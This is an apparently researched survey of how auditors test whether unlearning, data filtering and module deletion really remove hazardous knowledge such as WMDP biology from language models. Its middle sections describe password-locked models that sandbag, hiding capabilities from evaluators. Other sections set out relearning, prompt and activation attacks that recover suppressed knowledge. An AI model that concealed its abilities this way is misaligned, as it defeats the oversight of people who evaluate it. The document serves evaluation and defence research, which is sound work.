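Yoon and colleagues' standard can lead to a different conclusion, because it requires an unlearned model to be close to indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Suppose the forget set is a history of the WHO, but an encyclopedia in the retain set also gives the year. The retrained model would learn the year from the encyclopedia, so the unlearned model may keep it, which Deeb and Roger's standard doesn't allow. Setting every weight to zero would meet Deeb and Roger's standard but not Yoon and colleagues', since the result would be nothing like a retrained model. Deeb and Roger's standard fits an audit of dangerous knowledge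 better, because the danger depends on whether the model holds the fact, not on which document supplied it.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because it would require training many copies in worlds with different facts. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment instead.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The experiment has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. Two of Deeb and Roger's are that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that the game Pac-Man came out in 1980.
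2. Divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Make the model unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Training on T should also correct the model's answers on V if unlearning only gave it a general habit of getting such facts wrong, but not if unlearning removed the facts, because V can't be worked out from T. The auditor can also train on T for a long time without teaching the model the answers to V, which isn't possible when the training data and the test cover the same facts.

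Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, using four collections of facts. "Years" covers 20th-century events and their dates. The second collection sorts questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into broad categories with little in common. WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions left from WMDP's 3,260 after overlaps were removed. "Random Birthdays" pairs invented names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They divided each collection into five groups of 157 facts, used four (628 facts) as T and one as V, and ran the test twice with different choices of V.

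They tried gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on statements of wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the score on retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

### How much came back

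Deeb and Roger measure the outcome by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's score on V after retraining).

Retraining the original model as well controls for any benefit from practice with the question format. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. On Years, retraining brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model, cutting its score on retained material to 25 per cent.

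A recovery rate of 88 per cent slightly overstates what survived, because some of the right answers are guesses. Suppose that after the same retraining the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned one 53. The recovery rate is 53 ÷ 60, or 88 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and without it the rate is

(53 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25) = 28 ÷ 35 = 80 per cent.

The correction matters more when unlearning works better. A model that had lost every fact would score 25, so its recovery rate would be 42 per cent without the correction and zero with it.

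Chance and shortcuts can't explain the result either. With so few questions, each score could be off by about five and a half points, and Deeb and Roger reported the best of several training settings, which favours the attack, but neither effect is nearly large enough. Retraining may have taught the model some shortcut on WMDP-Deduped, such as choosing the longest option, but the recovery rate was also at least 88 per cent on Years, where every option is a year and length doesn't indicate the answer.

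For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. Guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25 per cent if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so little was left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to undo than facts from pre-training. Tests such as TOFU, which add invented authors by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on real knowledge. The birthday result was also sensitive to a small flaw in an earlier draft's data, where a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. Retraining recovered the facts in that draft, but after Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, it recovered few of the facts unlearned with those two methods.

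### Later methods under the same test

These results date from 2024, and researchers have since tested newer methods the same way. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which block knowledge that other layers still hold. Its method looks for the groups of layers that training on the forget set affects most. It places each group in a copy of the original model, where no cover layer can interfere, applies unlearning to the group there, and then moves it back.

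Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at directions in the activations instead. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts them along the strong directions, and retraining quickly shifts them back. After t steps of retraining, the share of the change undone along a direction is roughly

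1 − e^(−c × σ² × t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 99 per cent of a change along one direction, it has undone less than 5 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore steer unlearning towards the weak directions, and they got their best results by combining this with two earlier techniques.

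The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama models with eight billion parameters answered correctly. The columns for the new method show Guo and colleagues' method in their rows and the best combination in Xiao and colleagues' rows.

| Experiment | Facts | Original model | RMU after retraining | New method before retraining | New method after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
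| Guo and colleagues | Years | 63.2 | 68.3 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 88.5 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP biology | 64.0 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Years | 68.4 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The 2024 finding therefore still largely holds for RMU, but no longer for every method. Once guessing is subtracted, Xiao and colleagues' best combination left 20 per cent of the original score on cybersecurity, 14 per cent on Years and 4 per cent on biology. The models' general knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original. Guo and colleagues' method was less consistent. On Zephyr, retraining raised the WMDP score from 23.6 to 42.7 per cent.

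A low score after retraining still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Xiao and colleagues' formula describes how slowly retraining undoes a change, and it implies that more retraining would undo more of the change. However, they argue separately that an attacker's training signals along the weak directions would tend to cancel out. They also accept that jailbreaks and compression might bring knowledge back where retraining on T does not.

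Deeb and Roger point out that the test could also fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because training on T might then reveal nothing about V. They tested a mild version of this on a model that certainly still held its facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to make it unlearn some birthdays and keep others. Its score on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on T quickly raised the score on V to 83 per cent. The test therefore worked on a model that hid only some birthdays, at least when the hiding was confined to known layers.

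### Other ways to rule out teaching

The most direct control is to give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, and the model's best score on V was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing. The corresponding test on Phi-1.5 revealed the problem with TOFU. This control is easy to run with invented facts, but for real facts auditors need an oracle model, trained from scratch without that knowledge, and few have one.

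An auditor can also retrain the model on unrelated text, which can't contain the answers. The honesty training of censored Chinese models used this method, as did some of Che and colleagues' attacks. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that training on 1,000 general instructions brought back target knowledge in most of the unlearned models it tested, all of which had scored zero beforehand. In *BLUR* (2025), even training on Lorem Ipsum, a nonsense Latin filler text, slightly improved the answers.

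When unrelated text fails to bring knowledge back, however, the reason may be its sentence structure. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences structured like the unlearned ones restored almost all the lost knowledge after about 24 steps, while sentences structured like the test questions had a much weaker effect. An auditor should therefore try text in several forms, including the one the developer used for unlearning.

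Fine-tuning on unrelated text cannot teach a model the tested facts, but it may still teach the model how to take the test. Feng and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned models in two ways. When they counted the most probable letter as the answer, fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy on WMDP biology. When they compared the probabilities of each option's full text, accuracy recovered much less, particularly for models trained with NPO. Part of an apparent recovery may therefore be a regained ability to pick letters, so an auditor who expects users to ask open questions should score open answers.

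A prompt can also give a model knowledge it lacked. Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token prompt opening that raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology to about 54 per cent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry 100 × log₂(32,000), or roughly 1,500 bits, which is slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to specify the right option for 55 per cent of 1,300 questions. The search used fewer than ten questions, though, so it's hard to see how the string could have come to contain all those answers. But Feng and colleagues optimised an opening on a model that had memorised the test, and that opening raised an ordinary small Llama model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Without a comparison opening optimised on a model that hadn't memorised the test, one can't tell how much of that rise came from leaked answers and how much from a better prompt. Feng and colleagues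 recommend that auditors state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may supply.

Some researchers measure how fast a model relearns, on the presumption that the fewer steps or examples it needs, the more it still knew. Deeb and Roger object that this speed means little unless it is compared with how long a model without the knowledge would take to learn it. Some defences also slow down fine-tuning without removing any knowledge, so slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

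*UNO* (2025) tests unlearning in image generators, using as its baseline an oracle model that never saw the forgotten kind of image. It compares how often the unlearned model and the oracle produce that kind of image after the same retraining. If the unlearned model relearns faster, it still held some of the knowledge. On a collection of handwritten digits, the unlearned models relearned more slowly than the oracle. They can't have known less than a model that had never seen the digit, so unlearning must have made retraining harder. An auditor who looked only at relearning speed could mistake this effect for especially thorough removal.

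### When elicitation fails although the knowledge is there

Elicitation can also miss knowledge that a model has. To measure how often this happens, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know in advance, such as the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built in 2024. A locked model's score with the password shows what successful elicitation should reach. These models also allow tests of skills such as programming, for which Deeb and Roger's method is a poor fit because programming is hard to divide into independent facts.

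Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

Fine-tuning fell short in several situations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that this result weakens the conclusions from such tests. Good demonstrations can also fail. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on correct reference answers left the model well below its hidden level, while training on answers in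 a style it could easily imitate closed the gap.

If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can grade answers, an alternative is reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's successful attempts. This often worked for code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A model locked into writing random tokens didn't improve.

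The subject of the training data also matters. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject left out of the locking wasn't very effective at unlocking the others, even though the lock had spread to such subjects too.

Taylor and colleagues tested elicitation on larger models and under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and another team had to work out which were underperforming. Of the two locked models, Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks, while Oak underperformed only on computer security puzzles.

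Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task brought out the hidden performance of both models, Oak and Cedar. The auditing team ran out of time to try this on Oak's puzzles, and the researchers tested it afterwards. Demonstrations of other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, probably because Oak's lock covered only the puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped with neither model. An auditor who suspects that a model is underperforming on a particular task should therefore obtain a correct demonstration of that task.

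The same experiment shows that fine-tuning can raise a model's score by more than its hidden ability accounts for. An ordinary model gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions after one demonstration. Oak gained about 35 points on its puzzles, although the password restored only 13, so well over half of its gain must have come from something other than removing the lock, such as learning to use the tools better. Even when the auditing team was allowed to fine-tune, it classified only two of the five models correctly.

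An intervention that leaves the weights unchanged avoids some of this uncertainty. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that comparison found that fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but steering could not. Le and colleagues instead set the activations along one direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance, as much as fine-tuning did. The edit sets the same value for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

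Its weakness is that it needs the honest value, which for these models came from running them with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. It uses a prefilled reply instead, but this is an imperfect reference because it recovers only part of the hidden ability. Le and colleagues' edit also recovered only 44 per cent on one of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and it failed on a locked model with circuit breaking added.

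Success on password-locked models also depends on how strong the lock is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that 300 steps of gentle training did not really lock the model, which behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions. Almost any technique would appear to work on such a model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch with the lock built in. Fine-tuning eventually unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as much data as it did for models locked by later fine-tuning. An auditor who stops after the number of examples that was enough to unlock an ordinary password-locked model could therefore miss knowledge that a developer has hidden more deeply.

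## Data filtering and other ways of leaving nothing to find

When an auditor fails to recover knowledge from an unlearned model, either the knowledge is gone or the attempt was too weak. Data filtering should remove that doubt, because a model can't conceal what it never learned. How well it does so depends on what the filter misses and on what a model can do with new facts supplied in a user's question.

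### Sorting 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a model from learning the biology that WMDP tests. Their main training set held about 410 million web documents, far too many for experts to read, so they flagged suspicious documents with a method that took little compute and checked those with a more careful one.

One method that takes little compute is to filter documents with a list of keywords. A large Llama model picked out specialist terms from some 15,000 papers on the target subjects and then checked each term again. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in papers on those subjects rather than in general biology papers. A similar list for filtering out opera would include "libretto" but not "stage". The final list had 6,178 terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of them and went into the training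 set without further checks.

A classifier then scored each of the remaining documents. O'Brien and colleagues had trained this small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles so that it would recognise the subject outside scientific writing. They set the cut-off very low so that the classifier would reject doubtful cases.

They compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the main training set and 9.36 per cent of the more specialised text used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main set the same way but used the classifier on the later text, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Other documents replaced the removed ones, so all the models were trained on the same amount of text. Running both stages over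 everything would take 0.83 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

The keyword list makes many mistakes, mostly by removing too much. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the documents on the target subjects, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were about something else.

### Scores with and without listed options

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Before comparing these models on WMDP, the researchers had to fix the benchmark, because three other models picked the right answer 50 to 55 per cent of the time when shown only the four options without the question. They dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

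The researchers also made a version of the test without listed options. The model receives the question with one possible answer at a time, and they record the probability it assigns to each answer's text, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. They removed questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

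The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25 in every column.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options listed | WMDP biology, options not listed | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the questions had no listed options. When options were listed, they scored nine or ten points above chance, and with 868 questions, luck would rarely account for more than three points. The filters removed only 40 to 50 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. The remaining advantage may come from shortcuts that remained after the repair, or from general biology knowledge that lets a model rule out an implausible option. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice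 version would probably conclude that the filtered models knew more than they did.

The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the harder version, so there was little knowledge for filtering to prevent. These results are therefore weaker evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have known the subject well.

The filtered models might also have scored badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that contained terms from the keyword list. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

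### Retraining on biology and on Wikipedia

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on all 24,453 papers that the keywords came from. The retraining ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, taking 17 hours on two processors. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text and then given circuit breaking.

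This attack is still small, using less than 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

Retraining a model on the target papers can reveal knowledge it kept, but it can also teach the model the answers. An auditor can therefore learn more by retraining on Wikipedia articles, which O'Brien and colleagues also tried. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under this harmless training, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if they had no knowledge to recover.

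Before any retraining, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions. An auditor who ranked the models by that score would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models knew the least.

A higher test score after retraining may not reflect knowledge of the subject. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and added the false versions to the training text, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. Training on the false papers often raised the models' WMDP scores instead. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models more attentive to biological vocabulary and better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. An auditor who retrains a model on real papers could run the same retraining on falsified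 ones and treat only the difference between the two results as possible evidence of knowledge.

### What the filtered models could still do

One attack did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues chose small changes to the models' activations to make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes on the test questions. The attack was surprisingly effective when the answer options were listed, but not when they weren't. If it had uncovered facts, scores should have risen in both cases. The researchers suggest that it instead made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general.

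The filtered models could also use the knowledge filtered out of their training data when someone supplied it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, and the models answered them once from memory and once with the abstract provided. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one.

Circuit breaking, by contrast, disrupts a model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from, so circuit-broken models did badly even with the answer in the prompt. Models with both defences lacked the facts and also struggled to use them when supplied. But after hostile fine-tuning, all the models, including those with both defences, could answer from the abstract.

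A model that doesn't know about a subject may still be able to help with it. Suppose a developer filters everything about French geography out of the training data, and a user pastes in a railway timetable and a guidebook. The model can still plan the user's trip to Paris, because filtering out one subject doesn't remove general skills such as comparing sources, working through a calculation or noticing that two instructions conflict.

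The abstract test can't measure how much such help adds. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so a person with the abstract would hardly need the model. The model might help much more with a stack of papers that the person couldn't follow.

An auditor who finds that a filtered model lacks some knowledge should therefore test it again with relevant documents in the prompt and with whatever search tools the product will have. To measure the risk the model adds, the auditor needs to compare people who have both the documents and the model with people who have only the documents. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the auditor should also combine supplied documents with fine-tuning, because that combination defeated every defence in the study.

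### The same outputs from different weights

Filtering requires a new training run, so developers would like to make a finished model as ignorant as a filtered one. The obvious goal is to make it behave exactly like an oracle model that never saw the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching the oracle's behavior would be enough.

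They worked with small models whose training they controlled completely. In the language experiment, the original model had 100 million parameters and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but learned only from the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

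Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to copy the oracle's outputs on both the wanted and the unwanted material. At each token the training compares the two models' probabilities for every possible continuation, using

difference = Σ p × log(p ÷ q),

where p is the oracle's probability for a continuation, q is the copying model's, and the sum runs over all continuations. The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. During training it fell almost to zero. On Korean text, the model that had once known Korean now made nearly the same predictions as the model that had never learned it.

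The researchers next trained both models on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and judged each model by the rate that brought the material back fastest. The copying model relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle did.

For comparison, they also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the oracle. Its outputs matched too, but it relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Both models had learned to give nearly the same outputs from the same teacher, but they had started from different weights. The natural explanation is that the original model still stored much of its Korean and multiplication, and that copying the oracle had only kept them out of its outputs.

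This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on text. Even an auditor who had a perfect oracle and compared its probabilities with the audited model's token by token would have passed the copying model. Matching an oracle's answers, as in the tests with invented authors, is therefore necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient. An auditor needs to retrain both models or look inside them to find the difference.

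### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Developers seldom have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original model, then trained a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Companies already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The fresh network learns only from those outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that the unlearned model retains but does not show.

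This worked with all three unlearning methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. The distilled models relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the unlearned models they were trained to copy, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were poorer when the initial unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, RMU had cut accuracy to 62 per cent on the wanted operations and 6.8 per cent on the unwanted ones. A method that pushes the model's predictions on unwanted material towards uniform guessing had done better, with 80 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

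Training a fresh network costs a great deal, so the researchers looked for a compromise. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

The network is unchanged when α is 0 and entirely random when α and β are both 1. The main comparison used an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, which shrank each weight to 40 per cent of its value and added a little noise. Distillation then continued until the model had regained at least 95 per cent of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted material, or had gone through the training data once.

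They measured the benefit on a scale from unlearning alone to perfect filtering:

robustness = (result with UNDO − result with unlearning alone) ÷ (result with filtering − result with unlearning alone),

where each result is a model's performance after retraining on the unwanted material. More damage brought more robustness and needed more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing that retraining would take. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, where filtering needs a decision on every document. The computing comes on top of the original training, however, so the developer still pays for most of a second training run.

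UNDO was less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested it on WMDP with seven kinds of retraining. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its general knowledge score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since their distillation used text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. Developers could use more text, but the experiment does not show whether that would be enough.

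### Relearning speed can change when knowledge doesn't

The filtering and distillation results both rest partly on how slowly a model relearns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge that kind of evidence by pointing out that different sets of weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, 2 × 3 and 12 × 0.5 both equal 6, but adding 0.1 to the second number in each raises the first product by 0.2 and the other by 1.2.

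They rescaled some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' published models in a way that leaves every output the same. This takes almost no computing and adds no knowledge of biology. They then retrained the models briefly on WMDP biology questions. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model answered 68.9 per cent of the training questions correctly after 293 updates, and the model with the strong filter 58.5 per cent. With rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

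Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no protective effect once one allows for such changes. This goes further than their evidence, because the retraining was short, there were only three runs per model, and part of the gap remained on questions outside the training set. On those questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54 per cent and the original unfiltered model 60, though results varied by several points between runs.

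They are right, however, that fast relearning doesn't strictly prove that knowledge is present, even in the copying model that relearned Korean so quickly. They describe a simple mathematical model whose output carries no information about the right answers but which learns them in a single step. A stricter control would take a model trained on English and some third language, train it to copy the oracle, and then check that it doesn't learn Korean just as fast.

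The challenge does little to weaken the evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because that evidence includes their scores and the Wikipedia training as well as the speed at which they learn. An auditor can reasonably report that such a model lacks the knowledge, but to report that it would be slow to acquire it, the auditor would need to test the model against an attacker who first adjusts the weights.

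### Parts that a developer can delete

Filtering fails when the filter misses unwanted text, because the model learns from that text as well as from any other. Another approach is to assume that some unwanted text will get through and try to control where in the network the model stores what it learns from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a few units in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels as belonging to the subject can change only those units. On some of the text that clearly doesn't belong to the subject, the developer switches the reserved units off, so the model learns to do without them. The remaining text, including any unwanted text the classifier missed, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved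 units to zero.

One might expect the overlooked text to spread its contents through the whole network. In practice the reserved units, having specialised in the subject, absorb most of it. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was

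965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

With filtering, the corresponding share is 100 per cent by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A more realistic experiment removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, and one whose training data left out only the biology articles needed 325. A model treated with RMU needed 50. The deletion method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. The models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so the experiment measured only how well they predict text.

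Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects. Their models have a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run can produce five versions of a model, which would take five runs with filtering. They measure a model's command of a subject by the share of normal training that an ordinary model would need to predict the subject's text equally well. When half the training data had no labels, this share was 85 per cent after filtering and 60 per cent after removing modules. Removing modules therefore works better than filtering when the classifier is poor, but the model still retains much of its command of the subject.

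These methods require the developer to plan the deletion before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) tries to move knowledge within a finished model. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copying the existing ones used most for the unwanted subject relative to general text. Further training steered the subject towards the new experts and made the old ones work without them. The researchers then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the rest.

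They did this with three models much larger than those in the other deletion experiments, including a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each model answered correctly. The fine-tuning in the last two columns was ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, without the life-science material.

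| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Experts deleted, then RMU | Fine-tuned after deletion and RMU | Fine-tuned with the experts put back, then deleted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column and compare it with ordinary RMU, where the same fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5 from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. That is an improvement for a developer who still has to fine-tune a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have the deleted experts and can't put them back, so the second-to-last column is a better guide to what that person could recover.

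There, harmless fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5 from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent, almost exactly its score before RMU, and the same happened with Intern-S2. Deleting the experts seems to have removed some knowledge permanently, while RMU concealed much of the rest. An auditor who saw only the score of 32.4 could not have told how much of the loss came from each. The deletion also lowered general knowledge by four to six points in the biology versions of the three models, mostly in biology and health.

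### How far a low score can be trusted

The case for removal is strongest when only specialist documents contain the facts and the developer filtered those documents out of the training data from the start. A model trained this way scores at chance when it can't see the options, and training it on unrelated data doesn't restore any of the facts. An auditor who concludes that the model doesn't know them is then probably right. Applying this conclusion to the leading commercial models involves several assumptions.

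The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study had only 6.9 billion parameters and were not competitive with others of their size. There is some evidence that filtering works better in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, while larger ones depend more on text about the subject.

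Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend when they removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These trends are steep, but the largest models tested were much smaller than the ones auditors most need to judge.

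Whether a filter removes tokens or whole documents matters because unwanted facts often appear in passing. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages. A filter that removes only whole documents must either keep such a page or discard everything else on it.

Even an accurate filter can let a fact through if many documents mention it. Suppose 100 documents mention who wrote *Middlemarch*, and a filter has a 98 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them all is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. A model may need to read a fact more than once to learn it, so one missed document may not be enough to teach it. But widely known facts are much harder to filter out than obscure ones, so an auditor should expect a filter's success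 to vary from question to question.

A model may also infer facts that were filtered out of its training data. A developer could remove every statement that George Eliot died at 61, but a model that knows she was born in November 1819 and died in December 1880 can still calculate her age at death. Rosati and colleagues argue more generally that a model can be entirely independent of the excluded documents and still draw on other text that supports the same task. More capable models can presumably infer more, so results from small models may understate the problem. Roland and colleagues add that when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

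Most of the tests would not reveal such inferences, because each WMDP question tests a single fact and most of the deletion experiments measured only how well a model predicts text. To look for inferred knowledge, an auditor needs questions whose answers aren't in any single document but can be inferred from several that passed the filter.

Such questions are much easier to write if you know what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering had worked. Without those details, an outside auditor can only test the finished model, and may be unable to distinguish a fact that the filter removed from one that the model never had much chance to learn.

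## Whether internal readings can tell concealed knowledge from absent knowledge

An auditor who can read a model's activations doesn't have to trust its answers. In September 2026, Dingeto described a probe whose reading stayed high when models hid answers and fell after unlearning, so it seems able to tell concealed knowledge from absent knowledge. But other researchers have recovered supposedly removed knowledge from models unlearned in the same way.

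### What a probe measures

Activations hold only what a model computes while processing the current question, so a probe can find a fact only if that processing retrieves it or something closely related.

Jang and colleagues found a clear case of this difference. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, on a version of Zephyr unlearned with ELM. Putting Hindi filler text before the biology questions restored the model's answers and also made the probes accurate, although the weights were the same with and without the filler.

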